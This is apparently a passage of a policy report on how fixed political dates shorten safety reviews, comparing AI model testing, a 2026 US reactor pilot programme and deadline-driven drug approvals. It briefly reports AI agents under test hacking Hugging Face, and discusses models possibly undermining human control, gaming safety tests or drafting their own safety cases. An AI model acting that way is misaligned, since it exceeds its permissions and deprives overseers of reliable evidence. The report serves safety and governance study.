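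In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. According to its sources, an analysis completed after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, had rated the model's persuasion as borderline medium, and the company's rules allowed it to release a model rated medium. So the short testing window may have missed a real problem, but longer testing might not have stopped the launch.

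The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for testing that had once taken months. Some testers of the company's next model, o3, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. The newspaper also reported concern that the company often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the versions it released. OpenAI said the two were basically identical.

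The tester's remark about GPT-4 is the most useful detail, because even the EU's 20 business days would have ended before the tester discovered those capabilities. It is one anonymous recollection, though, and evaluators in 2022 were still developing their methods, so a team with today's tools might have found the same capabilities in the first week. McCaslin and colleagues cite press reports of this period when they warn that teams working under "intense time pressure" are more likely to make errors and misjudgments.

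Companies had made few promises that a shorter testing schedule could break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a release.

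Since then, the companies have become more willing to wait, at least after an incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18 OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that week it delayed a release, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In September it said that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,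 OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged two months earlier.

These cases only partly apply to a state AGI effort. A rival's conference is a commercial date, but it worked much like a summit, because a launch a few days later would have lost its effect. However, the company's staff could talk to reporters, while staff on a classified project would risk prison for doing so. OpenAI also slowed down only after a public incident, and a government that could keep such an incident secret would be under less pressure to react.

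### Whether more time would help

Extra testing time helps little if nobody knows how to use it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on those tests. On this view, a government that tested for another month would delay its launch and learn almost nothing about the most serious danger.

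METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives this objection some support. Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers don't want, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The report was 186 pages long and covered about six months, so a tight launch schedule doesn't explain its weaknesses. Running the same tests for a few more weeks would not have fixed most of them.

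The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own for it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but made no redactions.

Their reason for agreeing that the risk was low weakens the objection. They relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Evaluators establish those limits through elicitation, the part of testing that a short window damages most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. If a state project's safety case depended on the claim that its system wasn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a rushed assessment would weaken the only argument it had, and an AGI might be too capable for that argument to be made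 at all.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion of very low risk if it had seen only the original evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged after the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A few more months did settle the question, but by then the public was already using the model. That would be too late if a government had published the weights.

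Evaluators also learn more when they have more access. METR had extensive non-public data for a later review of the same topic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access and time both contributed to that judgement, though nobody can say how much each did. Even with extensive access, the evidence was hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

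Testing may also happen at the wrong stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, and a detailed public report at least every three months.

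Early access would also help with ordinary testing. Evaluators who had worked alongside a project for months could finish most of the set-up and adaptation before the near-final model arrived. If they did 7 of the 12 days of fixed work early, a 10-day window would leave five days for trials instead of none, enough to bring the bound to 0.12%. The remaining five days of fixed work would be mostly interpretation, which has to wait for the results.

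## How a fixed date changed a safety review: the reactors due by July 4, 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the US Energy Department ran a hurried safety review of new nuclear reactors that President Trump wanted running by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. Outsiders can follow much of this review, which is rare for a hurried one. Private companies designed and built the reactors, while the government chose the date and decided whether each one was safe enough to start.

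On May 23, 2025, Trump ordered the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of bringing each to criticality by July 4, 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. The companies and the department had 407 days. The same order allowed other test reactors two years from the day a company submitted a substantially complete application. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, as saying that research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction begins.

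Officials set the date before they had written any guidance, received an application or chosen a company. The Breakthrough Institute's *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* criticised this early on, although the institute favours nuclear power and thought the programme could be very valuable.

### A new reviewer

The independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen the safety of commercial reactors since 1975. Congress created it partly because its predecessor had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Trump's order bypassed the NRC by classing test reactors that sell no electricity as research reactors, which the Energy Department may oversee. The department therefore had to judge the reactors' safety and also get them built on time.

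The order also combined the jobs of judging applications and helping applicants within the department. For each applicant, the secretary had to form a team that included every office with authority to approve or oppose the application. The team was to help the applicant through quickly, and each member reported directly to the secretary. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told company heads in June 2025 that safety officials would do "whatever we need" to keep the government from holding them up, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*.

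The NRC lent about a dozen people, who worked with some 30 department experts on 11 designs from 10 companies. But ExchangeMonitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July* (2026) reported that Ted Garrish, the department's head of nuclear energy, told senators in March 2026 that the NRC was taking part as an observer. The department had promised to review major safety documents in 45 days, at a time when many experienced staff had left and a hiring freeze kept it from replacing them. In November 2025 its nuclear office emailed operators of university reactors to ask for volunteers.

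Only the reactor start-up Oklo has a design that allows a rough comparison of the two reviewers. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application because of "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and safety systems. The department then admitted three Oklo reactors to the pilot programme, including a test version of the rejected design. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had sat on Oklo's board until he took office. In June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis for Oklo's first Aurora plant. Oklo may have filled the gaps, since it says it never stopped working on its accident analyses, or the department may have asked for less. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing both files. Oklo did not meet the July 4 deadline.

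### Shorter rules and an optional environmental review

Federal regulations and internal "orders" govern the department's own reactors. The department can change the regulations only after publishing a proposal and taking comments, but it can rewrite the orders without telling the public. Over the autumn and winter of 2025, officials rewrote more than a dozen orders and shared them with the companies. The public learned of the changes only when Brumfiel, an NPR reporter, obtained copies.

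By NPR's count, officials cut more than 750 pages, leaving the new versions at about one-third of the original length. Seven security directives totaling over 500 pages became a single 23-page order. Officials dropped the requirement that one engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system. They also dropped a principle called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), under which operators must keep radiation doses below the legal limit whenever they reasonably can. They replaced a ban on discharging radioactive material into sewers, which had a few exceptions, with advice that such discharges "should be avoided".

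The department put the orders on a public website about a month after Brumfiel's story. It said the companies had received early copies as part of an "iterative effort", but the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved" on their covers, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*. That same winter, the department wanted to drop some worker safety standards, including ones for welding and respirators. Because those standards were regulations rather than orders, it had to publish the proposal first. Officials had the same deadline in both cases, but the public got advance notice only of the changes to regulations.

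It is hard to say how many of these cuts officials made because of the date. The administration wanted fewer rules anyway, and Wright cited cost and scientific evidence in his January 2026 memo ending ALARA. But some revised orders left out ALARA in August 2025, months before Wright approved the change, and that June an official told companies that a "streamlined set of requirements" was coming to support the reactor approvals. The deadline probably brought forward some cuts the administration would have made later, and may have led to others.

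In early February 2026 the department began letting companies ask to skip the main environmental review for advanced reactors. That review usually includes a written, public assessment of what a nuclear accident could do. The department said that some environmental analysis would continue, and that the reactors' fuel and safety features limit what could escape in an accident. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* reported that Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute thought the exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors, while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the designs had existed mostly on paper.

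### Approvals in the last six months

Companies began building their reactors while the department was still reviewing them. Aalo Atomics broke ground on its test reactor in about November 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *Aalo and Antares progress on Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in January Aalo announced it had completed its final design review, which took 16 hours over two days and involved 40 reviewers from the department and the NRC. In February a military aircraft carried Valar Atomics' reactor, without fuel, to Utah. A month later Garrish told senators that the department was still determining whether the reactors with approved preliminary analyses were safe to build.

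Deployable Energy had the tightest schedule. On May 22, 2026, the company announced that the department had approved its preliminary safety analysis, 106 days after work began (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE approves startup's preliminary safety analysis for test microreactor*, 2026). Its reactor went critical 39 days after the announcement. The steps normally left at that stage are a final safety analysis and a readiness assessment, in which a team reads documents, interviews staff on site and watches them perform procedures. The test was simple, so it needed less analysis than a power plant would, but the schedule left hardly any time to deal with a surprise.

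Reviewers did find problems. In May 2026 Christian Natoni, a deputy manager at the department's Idaho office, said that companies had submitted nuclear safety documents with "significant errors" because they had used AI to write them without properly checking the output. Another official described a gap in cybersecurity across the pilot programmes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRIC industry day highlights lessons learned from pilot programs* (2026). The errors Natoni described are evidence both that the companies were careless and that the department was reading what they sent.

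The last check before each start was the readiness assessment, for which the nuclear office borrowed 17 people from the department's environmental cleanup office. The teams separated findings that a company had to fix before start-up from those it could fix afterwards. The Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026) doesn't give the number of each. Those numbers would be some of the best evidence about the effect of the date, especially if findings moved from the first group to the second as July approached.

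### What the four reactors did

Four reactors went critical in time, all initially at "zero power", where the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat.

| Reactor and company | Place | Critical on | What it did by July 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | June 4 | Ran at zero power, with no equipment for removing heat or making electricity |
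| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | A state-run energy laboratory in Utah | June 18 | Started at zero power and was making tens of kilowatts of heat by the end of June |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | June 30 | Ran at zero power with a full-scale core |
| Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | July 4, at 12:20 a.m. | Ran at zero power, as a full-scale version of a planned 10-megawatt reactor |

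On July 1 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had met the president's goal, although only two reactors from the pilot programme had started. The department also counted a reactor from Deployable, which had applied unsuccessfully to the pilot programme but was in the successor the department had since created, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The American Nuclear Society's *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) judged that the department had met the order's spirit but perhaps not yet its letter. Aalo's reactor then became the third from the pilot programme to start, 20 minutes into July 4. The order had also described a programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's was outside them.

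None of the four produced electricity. A commercial power reactor has to run much hotter, carry the heat away reliably, turn it into electricity and keep its fuel intact through months or years of radiation, and its owner needs an NRC licence. A plant that generates 10 megawatts of electricity, the size Aalo plans, needs roughly 30 megawatts of heat. Valar's reactor was producing about a thousandth of that heat. Antares expects to generate electricity with later reactors, in 2027 at the earliest.

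Radiant Industries had planned a more demanding test, running its reactor at full power for 150 hours, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Advanced nuclear companies confident of meeting July 4 deadline*. Days before July 4, its chief nuclear officer said the reactor probably wouldn't be critical in time. One company's delay is weak evidence, but a deadline that counts any criticality favors companies that plan the simplest test.

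### Whether the date removed delay or scrutiny

Supporters think the nuclear industry needed the pressure. American companies had long moved from paper designs straight to commercial plants, so problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* concedes that officials chose July 4 for effect, but argues that the deadline cut some developers' timelines from a decade to a few years. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for ClearPath, a clean-energy group, similarly argue that the programme's real products are data, experience and confidence. They add that zero-power criticality, which physicists first achieved in 1942, is many steps from commercial power.

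Supporters also argue that rules for large power stations are too demanding for small prototypes, whose worst accident would be much smaller. The department had decades of experience with test reactors. Even Huff, who wanted the public to see the new orders, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it too strictly.

Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, warned that the reactor programme was "how to have an accident". In Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), Lyman called the race a public relations exercise. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, doubted that shorter rules would save time, because the detailed requirements had told contractors how to comply.

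The two sides mostly disagree about whether the deleted requirements would have caught anything. Putting one of the four reactors through the old review would test this, but nobody seems to have done so. Without such a test, the programme's success can't settle the argument. The companies clearly moved faster than usual, but we would expect that whether or not the deleted requirements were useful.

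The companies also moved quickly because they had private money and ready-made space at the Idaho laboratory, and because three of the four ran only zero-power tests. Deregulation therefore explains only part of the achievement, though critics also claim too much if they assume that every deleted page protected someone.

### What four starts without an accident can show

No report of an accident at any of the four reactors had come to light by early December 2026, and neither had an official audit of the reviews, though either may exist. The lack of reported accidents counts somewhat in the projects' favor, because even a small reactor can kill its operators. In 1961, a power surge in an Army reactor called SL-1 killed three men at the Idaho site. Four new teams started four new designs without any reported accident like that.

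But four clean starts are weak statistical evidence of safety. If each start had some chance p of a serious accident, the chance of four clean starts would be (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05, as in the earlier calculation for AI tests, gives p ≈ 0.53, so the record alone can't rule out an accident in about half of all starts. Nobody believes the risk was anywhere near that high, but that is because of physics and engineering analysis, and the four starts add very little to it.

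The reactors also ran at zero power, where the worst accidents can't happen. In a power reactor, the main danger is that radioactive material built up in the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt the fuel. A reactor at zero power accumulates almost none of this material, so the uneventful starts are weak evidence of how the same designs, or the same reviewers, would do at full power.

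The new orders cut back on record-keeping and raised the radiation dose that a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins. Minor incidents are now less likely to be recorded or investigated, so a lack of reported incidents is less informative than it was.

Regulators normally want much stronger assurance. The NRC's goal for large plants is no more than about one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the rule of three, operators would need about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to show from experience alone that they meet this goal. *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans* (2026), an American Nuclear Society article reposted by nuclear-news, reports that Valar plans a campus of 456 reactors in Utah, which would take about 66 years to build up that record. Regulators therefore rely on analysis done before a reactor starts, and a deadline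 shortens that analysis.

### Five ways to fit a review to a date

Officials never cancelled the reactors' safety review, and each company passed a release gate. But besides giving reviewers fewer days, officials and companies fitted the review to the date in five ways, all of which a state AGI project could also use.

| Change to the review | In the reactor programme | What an auditor could look for in an AI project |
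|---|---|---|
| Change the reviewer | The Energy Department replaced the NRC | A different body signing the decision, or a new label for the same system |
| Rewrite the criteria | Officials cut 750 pages from internal orders | Thresholds that changed after leaders chose the date |
| Choose an easier milestone | Criticality at zero power counted | A gap between what leaders first promised and what they launched |
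| Overlap testing with launch preparation | Companies built while the department reviewed | Contracts, installations or invitations older than the test results |
| Promise to finish later | Companies could fix some findings after start-up | Open findings without an owner or a closing date |

A government could change the reviewer by moving the decision about a model from an AI testing institute to the ministry that runs the project. A new label might be enough to do this. Trump's order changed who reviewed the reactors by classing the reactors as research, and a ministry could call the daily use of a model by 50,000 civil servants a "research pilot" to keep it outside the rules for deployment.

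Switching reviewers would probably be riskier and harder to notice with AI than it was with reactors. Idaho's engineers had worked with dozens of test reactors since 1951, so the new reviewer knew the subject. A ministry with its first AGI project might have almost no one who could judge the system except the people who built it. The reactor companies' move away from the NRC was also easy to notice, because Congress had given the NRC its powers. No American agency yet has similar legal power over frontier models, so a government could simply ask a friendlier tester.

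Officials might need to change only a few words to rewrite the criteria for an AI model. They could raise the score at which a hacking test triggers extra safeguards, or change "must repeat the test on the final model" to "should". A reporter couldn't discover this by counting pages. Evaluators also have good reasons to revise their tests, because models become too capable for them. Experts could compare the new wording for the reactors with decades of dose limits and operating practice, but critics of an AI threshold have no such record. They could ask the project to apply the new criteria to its previous model and see whether a model that failed the old criteria would now pass, which should take a few days at most.

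Choosing an easier milestone can make people safer. A government could reduce the hazard on the day by showing a recorded demonstration, as the Energy Department did for its Genesis Mission, or by running the model on an isolated machine. Nobody can turn Mark-0 into a power station overnight, because it has no means of carrying heat away. But an AI model on limited release is the complete model with restrictions that staff could lift in an afternoon, and a thief who copied the weights would get all of its abilities. The easier milestone therefore protects people only if widening access requires a new assessment.

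The Breakthrough Institute worried that reviewers would feel great pressure to say yes once companies were far along, though it didn't object to overlap as such, which is normal in engineering. In an AI project, engineers might connect the model to ministries' computers and train the staff who will use it while evaluators are still working. A bad result would then mean undoing that work. The pressure might be weaker than with reactors, because repairing a model costs less than rebuilding a reactor. But a model still in training changes during its review, unlike a reactor.

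The institute suggested "hold points", where reviewers stop and decide on one stage at a time instead of giving a single yes or no by July 4. Valar's reactor start-up used a similar process, in which a joint test group had to sign off on key steps, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Valar’s Ward 250 reaches criticality in Utah* (2026). An AI project could also widen access in steps. But while instruments can track a reactor's heat as it rises with power, a model can seem harmless at each step until someone finds the right prompt or connects it to the right tool.

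An AI project that promised to finish later could release the model on the anniversary and complete the slowest tests, or the safety case itself, in the following weeks. The reactor programme at least had a corrective plan for each finding and paperwork to show that the company had closed it. If a late test finds a serious fault, an operator can also shut down a reactor, whereas a government can't recall published weights.

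Later checks can shrink too. Supporters of the pilot programme could answer critics by saying that the NRC would still examine any commercial version, but an agreement between the department and the NRC already called for a faster path for designs the department had authorised and tested. The NRC also said it would build on sound analyses without repeating them. On October 22, 2026, it finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from the department's reactors, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. Reusing good data is sensible, but an error in a hurried analysis could pass into the later review unless the NRC does its own analysis, as Macfarlane urged. Errors in an AI assessment could spread in the same way if officials approved a model for a few hundred staff and the reviewers of its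 general release then started from that approval.

A hurried team may also ask an AI model to write its safety documents, as some of the reactor companies did. In a state AGI effort, the model that drafts the safety case could be the one under review, or a closely related one. Natoni's remedy, having experts check the output, would use up much of the time the team hoped to save. It would also be harder to carry out for AI than for reactors, because nobody can check a claim about a new model's motives as reliably as a reactor expert can check a calculation against known physics.

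The reactor programme also had more projects than it needed, which a state AGI effort probably would not. The department needed three successes from 11 projects and could add more through the Launch Pad. If each of the 11 had a 40% chance of being ready, independently of the others, at least three would make the date about 88% of the time. Reviewers could let Radiant and Oklo run late without the president missing the anniversary. A government with a single AGI system would have only a 40% chance of making the date, and a reviewer who held that system back would be cancelling the event.

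## Whether approvals rushed before a date prove less safe

Four reactor starts are too few to show whether a hurried review lets more faults through. Drug regulators have approved thousands of medicines, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects for years afterwards. Researchers can use these records to check whether medicines approved just before a given date proved less safe than the rest. The comparison is hard to interpret because those medicines may have been riskier from the start.

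### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied 3,312 drug approvals in the United States from January 1980 to September 2016, and 4,871 in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014. December accounted for 18.64% of all approvals, about two and a half times the average share of the other months. The economists knew of no country that formally judges its drug regulators on their calendar-year output, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports its output for a year that ends in September.

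Regulators also approved about 50% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in its other ten-day periods. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. This match with local holidays is good evidence that staff were finishing pending work before a break, since a surge caused by drug companies' schedules would probably have appeared everywhere at once.

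Only the American and European records allowed a comparison of side effects. Cohen and colleagues found about 20% more reports of side effects for drugs approved in December than for drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. In the American data, after they adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, reports of deaths were about 24% higher and reports of serious events, which include hospitalisations, life-threatening injuries and disabilities, were about 29% higher. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month had a similar excess of all reports in the United States, but only about 8% in Europe.

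The economists checked whether the drugs approved in December were different from the rest. These drugs were no more likely to be chemically new, or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body, so they don't seem to have been harder to judge. Drugs whose official review period was due to end in December had no more reports than others, which suggests that the actual approval date mattered, rather than companies timing weak applications for a busy month. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug also drew about 10% more reports.

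One of the study's checks looked at drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year, when American reviewers have no reason to hurry. These drugs should have ordinary safety records. The difference in reports of all side effects together was small enough to be chance, but reports of deaths and serious events were about two-thirds higher, a statistically significant difference. The method may therefore be picking up hidden differences between drugs. The Thanksgiving estimate, more than three times the usual number of death reports, is also hard to believe at that size because it depends on the approvals of a single week each year. The December estimate uses far more drugs and deserves more weight.

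Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the resulting deaths. American and EU regulators approved 77 drugs in an average December, and drugs approved in other months drew about 1,200 reports each. A 20% excess for the December drugs comes to about 18,500 extra reports. Since 7.6% of American reports concern deaths, that gives about 1,400 deaths a year, or 9,000 under less conservative assumptions. But a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the estimate leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. The economists say they can't tell whether the public gained or lost overall, but that even if regulators are generally too cautious, relaxing the standard only at the end of the year makes little sense.

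### Smoothing and the holding tank

They suggest two remedies. One is to spread approvals more evenly over the year, for example with a rule that no month may have more than twice the average of the previous 11. On their figures, this cap would have cut approvals in an average December outside the United States by about a third. It would not have affected an average American December, which had 15.07% of the year's approvals, just under twice the average for the earlier months. But drugs approved in American Decembers also had the extra reports, so a cap on numbers could miss the problem.

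The other remedy is a "holding tank". If regulators approved a drug at a year-end, at a month-end or just before a long holiday, they would review it again after the date had passed, say in early January, before giving final clearance for sale. This delays sales by a few weeks, and it works for a single drug as well as for many approved at once. But reviewers who know a second review is coming may take less care over the first. They may also be reluctant to reverse their own decision, so the second review would be more useful if other people did it.

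### Approvals just before a legal deadline

Older research concerns official deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted time limits on its reviews. It had six months for "priority" drugs, those that promise to significantly improve on existing treatments, and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. It had to meet these limits in nine of ten reviews or risk losing fee money that paid its staff. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that under the new limits a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. Approvals had not bunched in this way before the law.

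Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already compared the safety of these drugs in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They measured how often drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. They reported the results as odds ratios. For rare events, an odds ratio of 2 means the event was roughly twice as likely.

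The FDA immediately disputed the result. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" and called the deadlines "guidelines", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. An FDA spokesperson added that the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary. Three of the agency's staff replied in the journal, and the FDA published its own count of 314 drugs. The table gives odds ratios for drugs approved just before a deadline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures in the FDA's row are calculated from its published counts.

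| Source | Safety withdrawals | New boxed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008 | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) |
| FDA, drugs approved through 2005 | 2.2 (0.7 to 7.4) | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 337 drugs | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |

The FDA's figures point in the same direction as the others, but the differences are smaller and chance could explain them. The ranges are wide because withdrawals are rare. The FDA counted only 11, five among its 88 deadline approvals and six among the other 226. If one of the five had belonged to the other group, the odds ratio would have fallen from 2.2 to about 1.5. One of the five was Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved three days before its six-month deadline. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

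Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study's data contained clear errors and that the study left out obvious differences between drugs. With corrected data, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but he and his co-authors could also check the records closely. A later study of more than 200 drugs found that closeness to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or warnings. It was reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. The later study also had only 11 withdrawals, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

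*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) had more events to analyze, because 32% of the 222 drugs it followed later had a safety problem of some kind. Drugs approved close to a deadline had these problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the others.

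The figure for quick reviews suggests how a deadline effect could arise without carelessness. Reviewers can approve a drug with clean results early, while a drug with worrying results takes all the time allowed. Drugs approved near the deadline would then do worse later even if reviewers took equal care over all of them. This objection applies less to comparisons by calendar month, because December can fall at any point in a review. Carpenter and colleagues do offer some evidence of haste. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. The agency also consulted its outside advisers less often after the deadlines were introduced, although the evidence that it skipped them for deadline approvals in particular was weaker.

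Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 law don't settle whether rushing to meet a date makes approvals less safe. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in boxed warnings between the two groups. PNHP, a campaign group of American doctors, described a study in which 26.7% of drugs approved after the law received warnings or were withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Medicine and the monitoring of side effects changed over the same years, so neither result isolates the effect of a date.

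Based on the drug evidence, rushing approvals to meet a date probably leads to somewhat more safety problems later. The true increase is probably closer to Cohen and colleagues' 20% or Downing and colleagues' 1.9-fold than to the sevenfold figure for withdrawals.

### Tribute projects in China

Chinese officials sometimes have a bridge, tunnel or railway finished as a "gift" for a political anniversary. *'Tribute projects' built on shaky ground* (He, 2011), an article in the state-owned China Daily, lists several that went wrong. The worst was a bridge in Fenghuang county, Hunan province, which collapsed during construction in 2007, killing 64 people and injuring 22. Local quality inspectors said the builder had cut the schedule drastically so that the bridge would be ready for the 50th anniversary of the surrounding prefecture. In Hangzhou, a subway tunnel collapsed during construction in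 2008 and killed 21 workers. A bridge in Zhengzhou, a gift for the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, lost about 30 of its 80 railings within two years.

Liu Qinglong, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, told He that local leaders usually serve five years and that completing big projects in that time helps them win promotion. If a project later needs endless repairs, the next leader has to deal with them. Zhou Hongjun, a law professor, wanted officials to stay responsible for a project's quality for life, which would make them bear more of the harm.

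These cases show that an anniversary can help cause a disaster, but a list of failures can't show how often that happens. Four bad failures would be one in ten if officials had built 40 gift projects, but one in a thousand if they had built 4,000. The failure rate of ordinary projects matters just as much, since Chinese builders in those years also had accidents on projects not promised for an anniversary. There are so many national, provincial and county anniversaries that a reporter who starts from a collapse can often find one close to its date. The drug researchers avoided this problem by counting every approval, including those of drugs that caused no trouble.

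The explanation for the Fenghuang collapse is also open to doubt, because the inspectors who blamed the company's schedule were local officials, and other local officials presumably wanted the bridge ready for the celebration.

### What carries over to AI

A date probably affects reviewers' care in AI projects too, because the effect doesn't depend on anything particular to drugs. Agencies in both fields need finished work to show. The FDA cites its number of approvals when it asks Congress for money, and the Genesis Mission's director gave lawmakers demonstrations. The December surge in drug approvals also happens under fairly mild pressure, since no one orders it. A president who has promised a system by a summit would press much harder. But part of the surge comes from a backlog of unfinished cases, which a project with a single AI system doesn't have.

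The size of the effect in drug approvals does not apply to AI projects. A drug reaches the regulator after years of human trials, in which about 90% of candidates drop out. A hurried reviewer may misread the results or approve too high a dose, but the results exist. In an AI project, a political date can prevent evaluators from producing the evidence at all, which could make the effect larger. But errors may be quicker to correct in AI, at least while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. For drugs, half of all boxed warnings in the study that PNHP described came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years.

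An average over common side effects is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. AJMC, an American journal on managed care, reported that 23.2% of 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 had needed some safety action by 2024. Researchers can therefore compare about 130 drugs that needed action, whereas a state AGI project might have one serious accident, after which no further measurement is possible.

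Drug companies make drugs, and a separate agency, the FDA, reviews them. FDA staff don't lose years of their own work when they refuse an application, yet dates still seem to affect their decisions. The separation also mattered in 2020, when the agency had to judge COVID-19 vaccines around a presidential election. A state AGI project may have no separate reviewer if the ministry that builds the system also decides whether it is safe, as the Energy Department did for reactors it was under orders to get running. The drug figures may therefore understate the danger of rushing AGI approvals. But reviewers inside a project may know the system far better than an agency that sees only what a company submits.

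Spreading approvals over time doesn't help a government with only one AI system, but delaying release after the announcement could. The leader would announce the system on the anniversary, and only the testing team would use it until evaluators had checked it again a few weeks later. If the government wanted the second check to count, it would have to leave the release date out of the speech, or the evaluators would be working to a new deadline.

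## COVID-19 vaccines and political dates in 2020

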